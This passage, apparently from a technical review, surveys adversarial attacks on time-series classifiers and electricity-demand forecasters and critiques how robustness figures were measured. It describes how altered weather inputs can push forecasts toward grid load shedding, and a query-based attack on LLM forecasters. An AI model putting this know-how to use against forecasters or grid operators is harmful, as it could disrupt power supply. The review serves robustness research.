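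Targeted attacks, which could make a kettle look like a toaster, are closer to what a household trying to hide its appliance use would want. They succeeded in 58.5% of attempts on SmallKitchenAppliances. The very high success rates on RefrigerationDevices and ScreenType partly reflect errors ResNet already made. It misclassified 48.3% of the original refrigeration series, and with three classes, each of those errors already counts as a success for one of the two possible targets. About 24% of targeted attempts would therefore succeed with no perturbation, and BIM raised that share to 90.9%.

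### Newer classifiers

Both studies attacked a network design from 2016, and researchers have since built classifiers on quite different principles. Recent tests show that many of these are vulnerable too, but none of the five tests described here includes separate accuracy figures for FordA or FordB.

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports the broadest test of a supervised network, an attack on InceptionTime across all 128 datasets of the enlarged archive with changes of at most 0.1. InceptionTime is a convolutional network that runs filters of several lengths side by side. Its average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM and 43.7% under PGD. On a smaller selection of datasets, an 18-layer residual network fell from 80.7% to about 50% under each attack.

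These losses of 31 to 39 points are smaller than the 2019 averages, but that does not show that newer networks are more robust, because the datasets and attacks differ. Han used 1,000 very small steps, while Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used ten larger ones. Yet in Han's tests, BIM removed only about three points more accuracy than FGSM on InceptionTime and less than one point more on the residual network, compared with almost 13 points more in 2019. The many-step attacks may have stalled before finding the most damaging perturbation.

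*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested three classifiers on heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds, with ε = 0.25. They were InceptionTime; a temporal convolutional network, whose filters use only current and past values; and MiniRocket, which applies a fixed set of small filters and trains only a linear classifier on the results. Attack success rates ranged from 69% to 92%. MiniRocket was no more resistant than the others, so the vulnerability does not depend on deep training.

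The success rates are harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the final label differs from the true one, so mistakes that the classifier already made may count as successes. On their speech dataset, Phoneme, the 2019 ResNet misclassified two thirds of the test series without any attack. The reported sizes of the changes also don't fit the stated limit. A change of 0.25 at every point of a two-class heartbeat series from the archive would give a Euclidean distance of about 3 at most, but the reported distances for heartbeats run from about 10 to 19. Either these distances cover several series together or the changes were much larger than 0.25.

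Two recent studies include electricity data, and one of their datasets, PowerCons, closely resembles ItalyPowerDemand. Each series in PowerCons is one day of a household's electricity use in 144 readings, and the task is to tell whether the day falls in the warm or cold half of the year.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, attacked four kinds of network on PowerCons and five other UCR datasets, one of which records the power use of two freezers:

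- ResCNN, a convolutional network with shortcuts like ResNet's;
- a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward;
- S4, a state-space model, which updates a compact internal state at each step;
- PatchTST, a transformer that cuts the series into segments and learns which segments to compare.

The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases into one number between 0 and 1. Before the attack, every network scored above 0.75, and most scored above 0.9. A plain iterative version of FGSM lowered the average to about 0.14.

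However, no fixed ε limited these changes. Sokerin and colleagues took steps of up to 0.05, usually at least 40 of them, which is enough to move a reading by two standard deviations if every step goes the same way. They also trained a second network to detect altered series, with an F1 score of about 0.76. All four kinds of network can fail badly, but partly because the attack could make changes that are easy to notice.

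*GENADA* has firmer limits, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. It measures the fooling rate, the share of test series whose label changes, whether or not the original label was right. On PowerCons, the results in percent were:

| Attack | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.1 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| FGSM, ten steps | 11.3 | 67.4 | 88.7 |
| Best attack by a trained generator | 67.4 | 66.1 | 74.4 |

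The LSTM, a recurrent network, is vulnerable, but a study that reported only the ten-step attack would have called it safe. A single FGSM step changed more than three times as many labels as that attack. The generator in the last row, a separate network that learns from the target model's errors to produce perturbations, changed two thirds of the labels. The ten-step attack must have failed for some technical reason.

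Ten attack steps changed 89% of the convolutional network's predicted labels, so a classifier that tells the seasons apart by household electricity use can fail almost completely. These results don't show whether accuracy on PowerCons would hold up at ε = 0.1, as it did on ItalyPowerDemand.

The remaining group is self-supervised classifiers, which learn to summarise series without labels. They might be more robust, because many of them learn to give similar summaries to differently altered versions of the same series. The bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025) tested three of them on the 128 datasets at ε = 0.1. TS2Vec compares overlapping, partly masked segments of a series at several time scales. TS-TCC makes a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each series and learns to predict the later part of one from the earlier part of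 the other. Series2Vec learns to reproduce how similar two series are, without using altered copies. For each method, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) then learned the labels from the summaries.

The table gives average accuracy over all datasets, and accuracy on ItalyPowerDemand before and after PGD, in percent.

| Model | Before attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | ItalyPowerDemand before | ItalyPowerDemand, PGD |
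|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS2Vec | 76.7 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 95 | 95 |
| TS-TCC | 68.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 93 | 86 |
| Series2Vec | 72.4 | 64.3 | 56.5 | 51.9 | 93 | 76 |

ItalyPowerDemand stayed fairly hard to attack, but Series2Vec lost 17 points of accuracy on it, about four times as much as the 2019 ResNet lost under BIM. The data and the perturbation budget were the same, so ResNet's resistance must come partly from the model or from the attack's failure to find the worst perturbation.

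TS2Vec's small average loss of accuracy is the most encouraging result among the newer classifiers. Kroll attributes it to the comparison at several time scales, but it may instead reflect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients point in useless directions and make the model look more robust than it is. A universal pattern that Kroll found by trial and error, without gradients, lowered TS2Vec's accuracy by 5.5 points, as much as PGD did. PGD adapts to each series and uses the model's gradients, so it should have lowered accuracy more.

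Kroll raises this suspicion about TS-TCC, on which BIM did less damage than single-step FGSM, but not about TS2Vec. Each combination of model, attack and dataset was also run only once. But the gradients can't be useless everywhere, because PGD cut TS2Vec's accuracy from 75% to 43% on ChlorineConcentration, the simulated dataset on which ResNet had fallen to 11.8%.

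## How the loss depends on the size of the perturbation

Most of the classification results so far use a single perturbation size, ε = 0.1. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose it heuristically, following earlier work on images, and several later studies kept it. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a change of a given size means much the same in any image. Time series have no such range, so whether 0.1 is small depends on the signal.

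### What a tenth of a standard deviation amounts to

A z-normalised series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its root-mean-square value, the usual measure of a signal's typical size, is also 1. A perturbation of +ε or −ε at every point has a root-mean-square value of ε. Engineers compare two signal levels in decibels, and here the comparison is

$$20 \log_{10}(\varepsilon) .$$

At ε = 0.1, the perturbation is 10% of the signal's typical size, or 20 dB below it. Energy is proportional to the square of size, so the perturbation has 1% of the signal's energy. The table shows what four values of ε mean for an engine that measures 90 dB at the microphone and a household whose consumption has a standard deviation of 300 watts over the day.

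| ε | Level relative to the signal | Share of the signal's energy | Sound added to the engine | Change at each meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −26 dB | 0.25% | 64 dB | 15 W |
| 0.1 | −20 dB | 1% | 70 dB | 30 W |
| 0.25 | −12 dB | 6.25% | 78 dB | 75 W |
| 0.3 | −10.5 dB | 9% | 79.5 dB | 90 W |

The UCR series in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (2019) span about 6 units from lowest to highest value. On a chart 6 centimetres tall, ε = 0.1 would move each point of the curve up or down by 1 millimetre. The paper limits its own perturbations to about a tenth of the series' range, which allows changes of up to 0.33, more than three times the usual limit of 0.1.

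Adding a 70 dB sound to 90 dB engine noise raises the total level by about 0.04 dB, and even ε = 0.3 raises it by less than 0.4 dB, so a bystander would hardly notice a change in loudness. Producing the perturbation with a loudspeaker would still be difficult. FGSM picks a sign for each of the 500 samples, so the sound would have to reach the microphone in step with the engine noise, and the attacker would need to know that noise in advance. Altering the recording after it leaves the sensor is far easier.

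For the power meter, a perturbation that is small relative to the standard deviation can be large relative to most readings. Suppose a kettle draws 3,000 watts in 10 of the day's 720 readings and the meter shows zero for the rest. The standard deviation is then about 350 watts, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of 35 watts at every reading. The 710 zero readings would jump between +35 and −35 watts, which is implausible when nothing was on, even though 35 watts is small compared with the kettle's draw. National demand has no such stretches of zero readings. If its standard deviation over the day were 5 gigawatts, ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 500 megawatts at every hour, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station.

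### The two sweeps

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues varied ε on two datasets. On FordA, the network's accuracy under BIM keeps falling as ε grows, to almost 0%. Under FGSM, accuracy stops falling at large ε because the attack no longer produces series that fool the network.

The recovery in accuracy under FGSM at larger ε reflects a weakness in the attack and is not evidence that the network is robust. A budget of 0.3 includes every change that a budget of 0.1 permits, so accuracy under the best possible attack can only stay level or fall as ε rises. If measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed more damaging perturbations within its budget. The attacker can fix this with little extra computation by trying several step sizes up to ε and keeping whichever one works.

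A smaller oddity is that ResNet's accuracy under BIM reportedly falls to "almost 0.0%". Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe an attack on the network's predicted labels, so flipping every answer would correct the network's mistakes and leave accuracy at 8.2%, its original error rate. Accuracy could get close to zero only if the attack left those mistakes uncorrected. Perhaps the sweep used the true labels, or perhaps "almost 0.0%" describes the curve loosely. Either way, the network gets almost nothing right once the perturbation is large enough.

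BIM's step size and number of steps also affect a sweep over perturbation budgets. Ten steps of 0.05 can move a measurement by at most 0.5, so the curve is flat beyond a budget of 0.5 for any network, unless the experimenter also raises the step size or the number of steps.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues show the effect of ε on one day's demand curve from ItalyPowerDemand. Both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to change that day's label, but some other days changed label at 0.1, since BIM lowered accuracy on the dataset by 4.3 points at that value.

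Whether this demand curve was harder to flip than FordA depends on how one measures the change. The perturbation that flipped the demand curve has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × √24, or about 1.5, against about 2.2 for the perturbation of FordA's engine noise at ε = 0.1. The demand curve therefore flipped under a smaller total change than the one that sharply reduced accuracy on FordA. But the series themselves have lengths of about 4.9 and 22.4, so the change was 30% of the demand curve's length and 10% of the engine noise's. The relative figure is the better measure of how visible the change is at a typical point, and by that measure the demand curve was harder to flip.

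### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose we knew, for each series a network classifies correctly, the smallest ε that changes the network's answer (its threshold). Accuracy at any ε would then be the share of series whose threshold is above it. A curve of accuracy against ε therefore shows how the thresholds are distributed, while accuracy at a single ε shows only how many are above or below that value.

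A network whose thresholds all fall between 0.11 and 0.15 would lose no accuracy at ε = 0.1 and all of it at 0.15. Another might lose 20 points by 0.1 and only 10 more by 0.3. The first network looks much safer at the standard budget of 0.1, but the second looks safer at 0.15. An accuracy under attack reported without its ε could describe either network at almost any point on its curve.

The full curve also shows how researchers chose their perturbation budget. Gu and colleagues attacked three classifiers with ε = 0.25 because the success rate on InceptionTime rose little beyond that value. This is a reasonable way to get a strong attack without a needlessly large perturbation, but it bases the budget on the attack's performance rather than on any property of the data. Two datasets with different curves would get different budgets, and each would look highly vulnerable at its own budget.

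### Other ways to set the limit

A limit on the largest change per point lets the attacker alter every point slightly. A limit on total energy, or equivalently on Euclidean length, also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few points. On a series of 500 points, a Euclidean length of 2.2 allows a change of 0.1 at every point, 0.32 at 50 points, 1 at five points or 2.2 at a single point. The single-point change is a spike more than two standard deviations high, which anyone looking at a smooth curve would see.

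One can also limit how many points may change. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018) does this for a small network that classifies voltage waveforms by the kind of disturbance they contain. Its attack limits both the size of each change and the share of points changed. With changes of 0.03 at 10% of the points, the network already misclassified altered signals, and accuracy dropped sharply as either limit grew. Accuracy in such tests needs to be plotted against both limits, because a size limit of 0.03 means little without the number of points it covers.

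Engineers worried about faulty sensors tend to define the limits in yet another way. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), domain experts helped choose the disturbances for a classifier that reads signals such as spin rate and friction. These include random noise scaled to the signal's amplitude, a slow drift like that of a degrading sensor, randomly missing data and a rescaling of the whole series. The symbol ε stands for a noise level in the first, a slope in the second, the share of lost points in the third and a percentage in the fourth. Rescaling would have no effect on a z-normalised series, because the normalisation undoes it.

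### Spikes, smoothness and frequency

FGSM's perturbations, and often BIM's, jump between +ε and −ε, which can add a visible sawtooth to the series. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, call FGSM's attacks successful but, for this reason, easy to detect.

The sawtooth is easier to see on a smooth series than on a rough one. One can measure roughness at a point by the second difference, $x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1}$, which is zero on a straight line. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 has a second difference of magnitude 0.4 at every point. A daily demand curve shaped like one sine wave over 24 hours has a typical value of about 0.07, so the perturbation is a tenth of the curve's size but about six times as rough. Engine noise that oscillates once every ten samples has a typical value of 0.38, so it would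 largely hide the same sawtooth.

This may be why observers disagree. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) plots original series with their FGSM and PGD versions and finds the three largely indistinguishable by eye. The scale of the plot also matters, since most detail is lost when a long series is drawn in a small figure.

The smooth gradient method (SGM), introduced in 2022, attacks the spikes directly. It looks for a perturbation $r$ that changes the network's output probabilities as much as possible, and it adds two penalties, one on the perturbation's Euclidean length and one on the jumps between neighbouring points:

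$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |r_t - r_{t+1}| .$$

A larger λ gives a smoother perturbation that flips fewer labels. In its designers' tests on InceptionTime across the 128 datasets, SGM did about as well as BIM overall, usually with a smaller perturbation, but SGM without the jump penalty did better on almost every dataset. The designers also trained a small network to spot altered series. It was right only about 62% of the time on BIM's spiky output, against 50% for guessing, and SGM's output was the hardest to spot.

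They also used a nearest-neighbour classifier to check whether the perturbations had changed the true class of the series. On most of the datasets they tried, including FordB, it usually gave the altered series the same class as the original. On three datasets it put every altered series into one class, which suggests that the attack had changed the true class along with the prediction. The FordB result is weak evidence that the true class was preserved, since simple nearest-neighbour methods do badly on engine noise even without perturbations.

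Gu and colleagues want the opposite of smoothness. In their view, people notice slow changes such as a shifted level or a square wave, and overlook fast oscillation because it resembles ordinary noise. Their method, SFAttack, works in this way:

1. Find the class's shapelet, the stretch of the series that best separates it from the other classes.
2. Compute a perturbation that concentrates on that stretch and gives the rest a tenth of the weight.
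3. Convert the perturbation to frequencies, delete the lowest quarter and convert it back.
4. Take a small step, aimed at the most similar other class, and repeat.

The table gives averages over their nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Attack | Success rate | Euclidean length | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 78.2% | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| SGM | 81.0% | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| SFAttack | 83.1% | 10.6 | 2.0 |

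Gu and colleagues report a reduction in perturbation length of about 17.4% compared with the best earlier methods. The lengths look too large for the stated budget of 0.25, so only the comparison between attacks is useful. SGM should be the least conspicuous of the older attacks, but it shows no advantage in length or low-frequency content. Its perturbations are smooth and therefore consist of low-frequency content, so the second measure inevitably puts it at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues judged visibility by numerical distances and did not ask people to pick out the altered series, so it remains disputed which kind of change people notice more easily.

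Frequency also affects how large a perturbation has to be. Li and colleagues attacked five networks on all 128 datasets with SWAP, which pushes each series toward the class the network ranks second. When they added a penalty on the perturbation's low frequencies, the success rate hardly changed, but the average Euclidean length of the successful perturbations fell by 30% to 44%, depending on the network. For an 18-layer ResNet it fell from 0.50 to 0.32, with 91% of attacks successful in both cases. Spread evenly over 500 points, a length of 0.32 is a change of about 0.014 per point, a seventh of the standard budget of ε = 0.1. Attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change can therefore succeed with much less than the standard budget.

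Meters that average consumption over two minutes, and microphones that filter out high frequencies, remove much of a fast oscillation before the signal reaches the network. An attacker who relies on fast oscillation would again have to tamper with the data after the sensor.

### Limits taken from a real instrument

Unlike the studies above, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, based their budgets on measurements of how much the sensor actually fluctuates. Their classifier helps operators align bent crystals at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, but only within a tiny range of angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate a crystal while one monitor records particle losses near it and another records them at the absorber.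 At the right angle, losses typically fall at the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber.

A small convolutional network classifies each sliding window of the two signals by whether the crystal is channelling particles, not channelling them, or only partly trapping them, a shallower effect that operators want to avoid. A false alarm can end the search at a poor angle, and a miss wastes scarce beam time. The network classified 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly.

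Fink and colleagues distinguish two sources of disturbance. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, and fluctuations in the beam affect both together. The change at time $t$ on channel $c$ is therefore

$$\delta_{t,c} = \varepsilon_c^{\text{com}} u_t^{\text{com}} + \varepsilon_c^{\text{ind}} u_{t,c}^{\text{ind}},$$

where the attacker may set every $u$ anywhere between −1 and 1. From the noise in ordinary recordings, they set the shared part to 0.10 and the separate part to 0.02, in units of each channel's standard deviation. They regard this as a cautious upper bound on plausible fluctuations. The total of 0.12 is close to the 0.1 that others had adopted by convention, although another instrument could easily give a different figure.

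The network's software also normalises each window and pads short windows with zeros on the left. An attack on the normalised values can therefore produce inputs that no real signal could cause. For example, changing one normalised value moves the window's mean away from 0, and the software would never output such a window. Adding 0.1 to every value uses the attack's whole budget, but renormalising removes the change. A real signal could not change the padding zeros either. Fink and colleagues therefore built the normalisation and padding into the network, so that PGD could perturb the raw signal and compute gradients through every step.

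They then relaxed these conditions and measured robust accuracy, the share of windows on which the attack failed. They compared the figure from the attack library with the figure they got by running the altered signals through the real software. Foolbox and ART are two widely used attack libraries.

| Version of the limits | Library | As reported | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and separate noise, real preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
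| Shared and separate noise, real preprocessing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Same noise, mean and standard deviation frozen | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Same noise, padding open to change | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| One limit for all points, preprocessing applied | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| One limit for all points, preprocessing ignored | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The same network appears to withstand attack on 9.5% or 79.4% of windows, depending on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Much of the gap comes from changes that the real software would erase. Checking for these changes after the attack does not correct the estimate. When the attack could alter the padding, accuracy after the check was 91.9%, compared with 83.8% when the same library was run under the proper limits. The first figure was higher because the attack had searched among impossible changes and missed possible ones.

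Even with the preprocessing, robust accuracy depends on whether the perturbations follow the realistic noise structure. It falls from 79.4% to 66.9% when the two monitors can vary independently by the full amount, because most of those combinations could not come from a fluctuation in the beam.

Fink and colleagues also halved and doubled the budget, and repeated the test after training the network further on perturbed windows.

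| Budget (shared, separate) | Original network | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05, 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10, 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20, 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from the smallest value to the middle one lowers the original network's accuracy by 8 points, and doubling it again lowers accuracy by another 40. A test at only the smallest budget would therefore make the network look fairly robust, although its accuracy at the largest budget is too low for use. The further training helped most at the largest budget, and without an attack it raised the number of correctly classified windows by only one out of 296.

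These figures may slightly overstate the network's robustness. Under the study's definition, an attack fails if the predicted label stays the same, so a window that the network already misclassified can count as robust. The attack is also a search, so it can miss perturbations that would change the label, as the four-point difference between the two libraries shows.

In a last experiment, Fink and colleagues tested whether errors persist as the window slides forward. They computed a single perturbation for one recorded scan, within the same limits, to hide the channelling signal across windows 190 to 205. The network's answers switched smoothly from channelling to the partial effect throughout that region. An operator checking neighbouring windows for an isolated mistake would have seen them agree. Because the experiment used only one scan, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

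These results are also relevant to the archive's datasets, because Ismail Fawaz and colleagues added their perturbations to series that were already normalised and did not normalise them again. FordA's series all have 500 points, so padding cannot have distorted its result. If a perturbation of ±0.1 is unrelated to the signal, it raises the standard deviation by only about 0.5%, and renormalising would barely change the perturbation. The 70-point loss on FordA would probably remain after renormalising, but confirming this would require repeating the attack with that step included.

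### Random noise of the same size

A network that loses accuracy under attack may simply be sensitive to noise. The natural control is random noise of equal size, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues don't report one. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) measures classifiers' accuracy under Gaussian noise separately from their accuracy under FGSM and PGD.

The collimator study's recordings already include the monitors' ordinary noise, and its middle perturbation budget is an upper bound on that noise. The network classifies 93.9% of the recorded windows correctly, but adversarial perturbations within the same bound change its classification of about a fifth of them.

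Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, tested eight forecasting models on five datasets, two of which hold hourly records from electricity transformers. They compared clean inputs, Gaussian noise and an attack that estimates its direction by querying the model, with the size of the change set at 2% of each dataset's mean. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over the eight models.

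| Dataset | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1 | 0.218 | 0.225 (+3%) | 0.239 (+9%) |
| Transformer 2 | 0.347 | 0.357 (+3%) | 0.387 (+12%) |

The attack raised the error three to four times as much as noise did. The gap was wider in other cases, such as a GPT-4 forecaster on Istanbul road traffic, where noise raised the error by 11% and the attack by 56%. The attack did more damage than noise in 37 of the 40 pairs of model and dataset. Noise occasionally improved a forecast, as with GPT-3.5 on the second transformer, where the error fell from 0.372 to 0.342. Differences of a few percent for a single model therefore mean little, and the averages are more reliable.

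Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the perturbation on three of the datasets, and their attack continued to remove more accuracy than random noise as the size grew. Their attacker had no gradients and had to estimate a direction from the model's outputs. The gap between the attack and random noise should be even larger with exact gradients, as in the FordA experiments.

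## Attacks on forecasts of electricity demand

On ItalyPowerDemand, a classification task, BIM left the predicted season unchanged on most days. A forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand in megawatts and is nearly always slightly wrong, so an attack's effect is measured by the increase in forecast error rather than by lost accuracy.

When a study reports the rise in MAPE as a ratio, the same attack can look much more damaging to an accurate forecaster than to a poor one. Suppose an attack shifts every forecast by 10% of actual demand. A forecaster with a MAPE of 1.5% before the attack then has one between 8.5% and 11.5%, about six to eight times as large. A forecaster that started at 30% ends up at 40% at worst, an increase of one third.

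Against a classifier, an attacker can push the input away from the label that the network itself predicted. This fails on a forecaster because the squared difference between a forecast and itself is zero, and so is its gradient, so FGSM would leave the series unchanged. The actual future value would work as a reference, but nobody knows it when the forecast is made. An attacker can instead start from a slightly randomised series, or pick a direction and push the forecast up or down.

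### Swiss demand and the weather forecast

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) tried to push forecasts of Switzerland's total hourly demand in a chosen direction. That demand normally lies between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. They trained a feed-forward network (which takes in all its inputs at once), a simple recurrent network and an LSTM on 80% of the records from January 2015 to May 2017. The inputs were past demand, day-ahead temperature forecasts for cities such as Zurich, Basel and Lucerne, and indicators for the weather, the hour, the day of the week and the season.

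The attacker may change only the temperatures. Grid operators keep their models and demand records private but get weather data from outside services, which makes that data easier for an attacker to reach. A limit in degrees Fahrenheit caps the change to each temperature value, as ε does for engine noise. The main results use a limit of 4°F (2.2°C).

At each step, the attacker moves every temperature $x$ by a small amount α:

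$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the demand forecast. Setting γ to 1 lowers the forecast, and setting it to −1 raises it. The attack is BIM with the forecast in place of the loss.

The attacker does not know the network's parameters and so cannot compute the gradient directly. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that avoid this problem. In one, "learn and attack", the attacker trains a substitute model on historical demand and weather data and uses it to compute the temperature changes.

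In the other, the attacker has no data but can send inputs to the real forecaster and see its forecasts, as customers of commercial forecasting services can. To estimate the gradient, the attacker queries the forecaster with one temperature raised by a small δ and again with it lowered by δ, then divides the difference between the two forecasts by 2δ. If a temperature 0.1° higher gives 8,003 megawatts and one 0.1° lower gives 7,997, the gradient is about 30 megawatts per degree. Each temperature needs two queries per step, so 24 hourly temperatures for each of three cities require 144 queries per step.

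The table gives the MAPE on test data, in percent, with a limit of 4°F.

| Forecaster | No attack | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68 | 12.72 | 13.09 |
| Recurrent | 1.58 | 9.82 | 11.68 |
| LSTM | 1.51 | 9.04 | 11.87 |

The errors grew to between six and eight times their original size. The query attack did more damage than the substitute-model attack on all three networks because it measures the gradient of the real forecaster. On the recurrent network, it raised the MAPE about as much as an attack with full access. Even when temperature changes were limited to 1°F, the forecast moved by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. With a 5°F limit, it moved by more than 1,200 megawatts.

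Chen and colleagues report no control with random temperature changes of the same size. Their results without an attack partly make up for this, because the temperatures in the test data were day-ahead forecasts that already contained the weather service's errors. With those errors included, the networks' error was about 1.6%. Attacks probably do more damage because a weather service's errors tend to run in one direction for hours at a time, while an attacker can raise the temperature in one hour and city and lower it in the next, a pattern that would have been rare in the training data.

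The experiments favoured the attacker in three ways. The substitute learned from exactly the same data as the real forecaster, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less data or different data could weaken the attack. The attacker also knew what kind of network to imitate, so the experiments did not cover mismatches such as a feed-forward substitute for an LSTM. Finally, the attacker could alter the temperature input for every city and every hour. An operator who compared two weather services would have a good chance of noticing the changes, unless the attacker had broken into both.

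### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Forecast errors matter to a grid because power stations take time to start. The day before, operators use the demand forecast to decide which generators to switch on (unit commitment). On the day itself, they divide the actual demand among the running generators (economic dispatch). If those generators can't cover the demand, operators have to disconnect some customers to keep supply and demand in balance (load shedding).

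Chen and colleagues simulated both stages with seven generators that could supply 11,900 megawatts in total, well above the highest Swiss demand. The operator kept a reserve of 3% above the forecast. The attacker lowered the forecasts for ten weeks, again changing temperatures by no more than 4°F.

| Over 70 days | Substitute model | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Days with load shedding | 19 (27%) | 22 (31%) |
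| Days when demand rose or fell faster than the running generators could follow | 63 (90%) | 60 (86%) |

On one of these days, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500-megawatt generator switched off. Midday demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, and although the country had enough power stations, too few were running.

The size of the reserve explains much of this result. At a demand of 8,000 megawatts, a 3% reserve is 240 megawatts. That covers an ordinary forecast error of 1.6%, or about 130 megawatts, but not an error of 10%, or 800 megawatts. An operator with a larger reserve would have shed load on fewer days under the same attack. The study does not report on how many days the generators would have failed to follow demand with a correct forecast, so some of the 90% may not be due to the attack.

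Raising the forecast is less dangerous, since the operator only starts unneeded generators. Over three weeks of test data, small temperature changes added little cost, mostly for start-ups. Larger ones sometimes changed the whole schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. If that is the total extra cost for the day, it raises that day's cost by roughly a fifth.

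The simulated grid is much simpler than a real one, which exaggerates the damage from attacks in some ways and understates it in others. Because it has only seven generators, wrongly leaving one off causes a large shortfall. The simulated operator also never updates the forecast during the day and cannot import power. But the model has no power lines, so any generator can supply any customer and no line can overload. Chen and colleagues expected attacks to do more damage on a more realistic grid.

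Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, tested that expectation by adding power lines with limited capacity. They used two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 connection points, and gave each a generating capacity of more than 1.5 times its yearly peak demand. Each connection point with customers has its own demand forecast, and the attacker can tamper with the temperatures used in only some of these forecasts.

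An attacker who knows the grid's layout can look for lines and generators that are already close to their limits and pick a demand forecast that affects them. The attacker tries both raising and lowering that forecast, keeps whichever is more likely to change the operator's schedule, and repeats the process until the schedule changes or there are no forecasts left to alter.

With correct forecasts, the operator never had to shed load on either grid. On the 14-point grid, an informed attacker with a limit of 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Tampering with the forecast for a single connection point was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the layout and chose connection points at random had to tamper with more of them to cause shedding on as many days. On the one day that Chen and colleagues show for the larger grid, altering five or ten forecasts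 overloaded several lines and led to shedding, but a single day is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

### One household's consumption

A single home's electricity use is much harder to forecast than a country's, because one person boiling a kettle changes the total. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, attacked forecasts for one household, using almost four years of its meter data. They averaged the readings by hour and predicted power use from the previous 14 hours of seven measurements, including voltage, current and three sub-meters. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a GRU (a simpler recurrent network similar to the LSTM) on the first three years and tested them on the last.

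Mode and Hoque measured damage by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. With ε = 0.2, FGSM raised the RMSE by 19.9% on the CNN, 12.3% on the LSTM and 11% on the GRU. BIM, with 200 steps of 0.001, raised it more, as the table shows. The diagonal shows attacks with full access to the network. In the other cells, the perturbation was computed on one network and applied to another.

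| Perturbation computed on | RMSE rise on CNN | RMSE rise on LSTM | RMSE rise on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 25.9% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| LSTM | 16.9% | 22.9% | 11.2% |
| GRU | 16.5% | 11.7% | 21.7% |

Perturbations computed on the CNN kept about four fifths of their effect on the two recurrent networks. Perturbations computed on one recurrent network kept only about half of their effect on the other, although those two networks are more alike, so similarity of design did not predict transfer here. All three networks were trained on the same household's data, which helped the attacker, as it did in the Swiss study.

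The 26% rise is much smaller than the eightfold rise in the Swiss forecasts, probably in large part because household forecasts are already poor before an attack. The attacks can still badly distort the forecast for a single hour. In one hour, FGSM lowered the CNN's forecast from 2.10 kilowatts to 1.36, and BIM lowered it to 0.37. In another, FGSM raised a forecast of 4.51 kilowatts to 5.24, and BIM raised it to 6.94. Mode and Hoque chose these two hours as illustrations, so they don't show the typical effect.

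The perturbation budget is somewhat suspect because the paper plots normalised perturbations without stating the scale. If each measurement ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.2 would allow changes of up to a fifth of its full range. BIM reaches that limit only where all 200 steps go in the same direction, which helps explain why its altered series stay closer to the original than FGSM's. As on FordA, raising ε eventually stopped increasing the damage from FGSM but kept increasing the damage from BIM.

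The measurements are also physically linked. A home's power use is roughly its voltage multiplied by its current, so an attack that alters each measurement separately will often produce combinations that no real meter could record. The attack did not prevent this, so comparing the recorded power with voltage times current would expose many of the altered readings.

### Forecasters trained on other people's data

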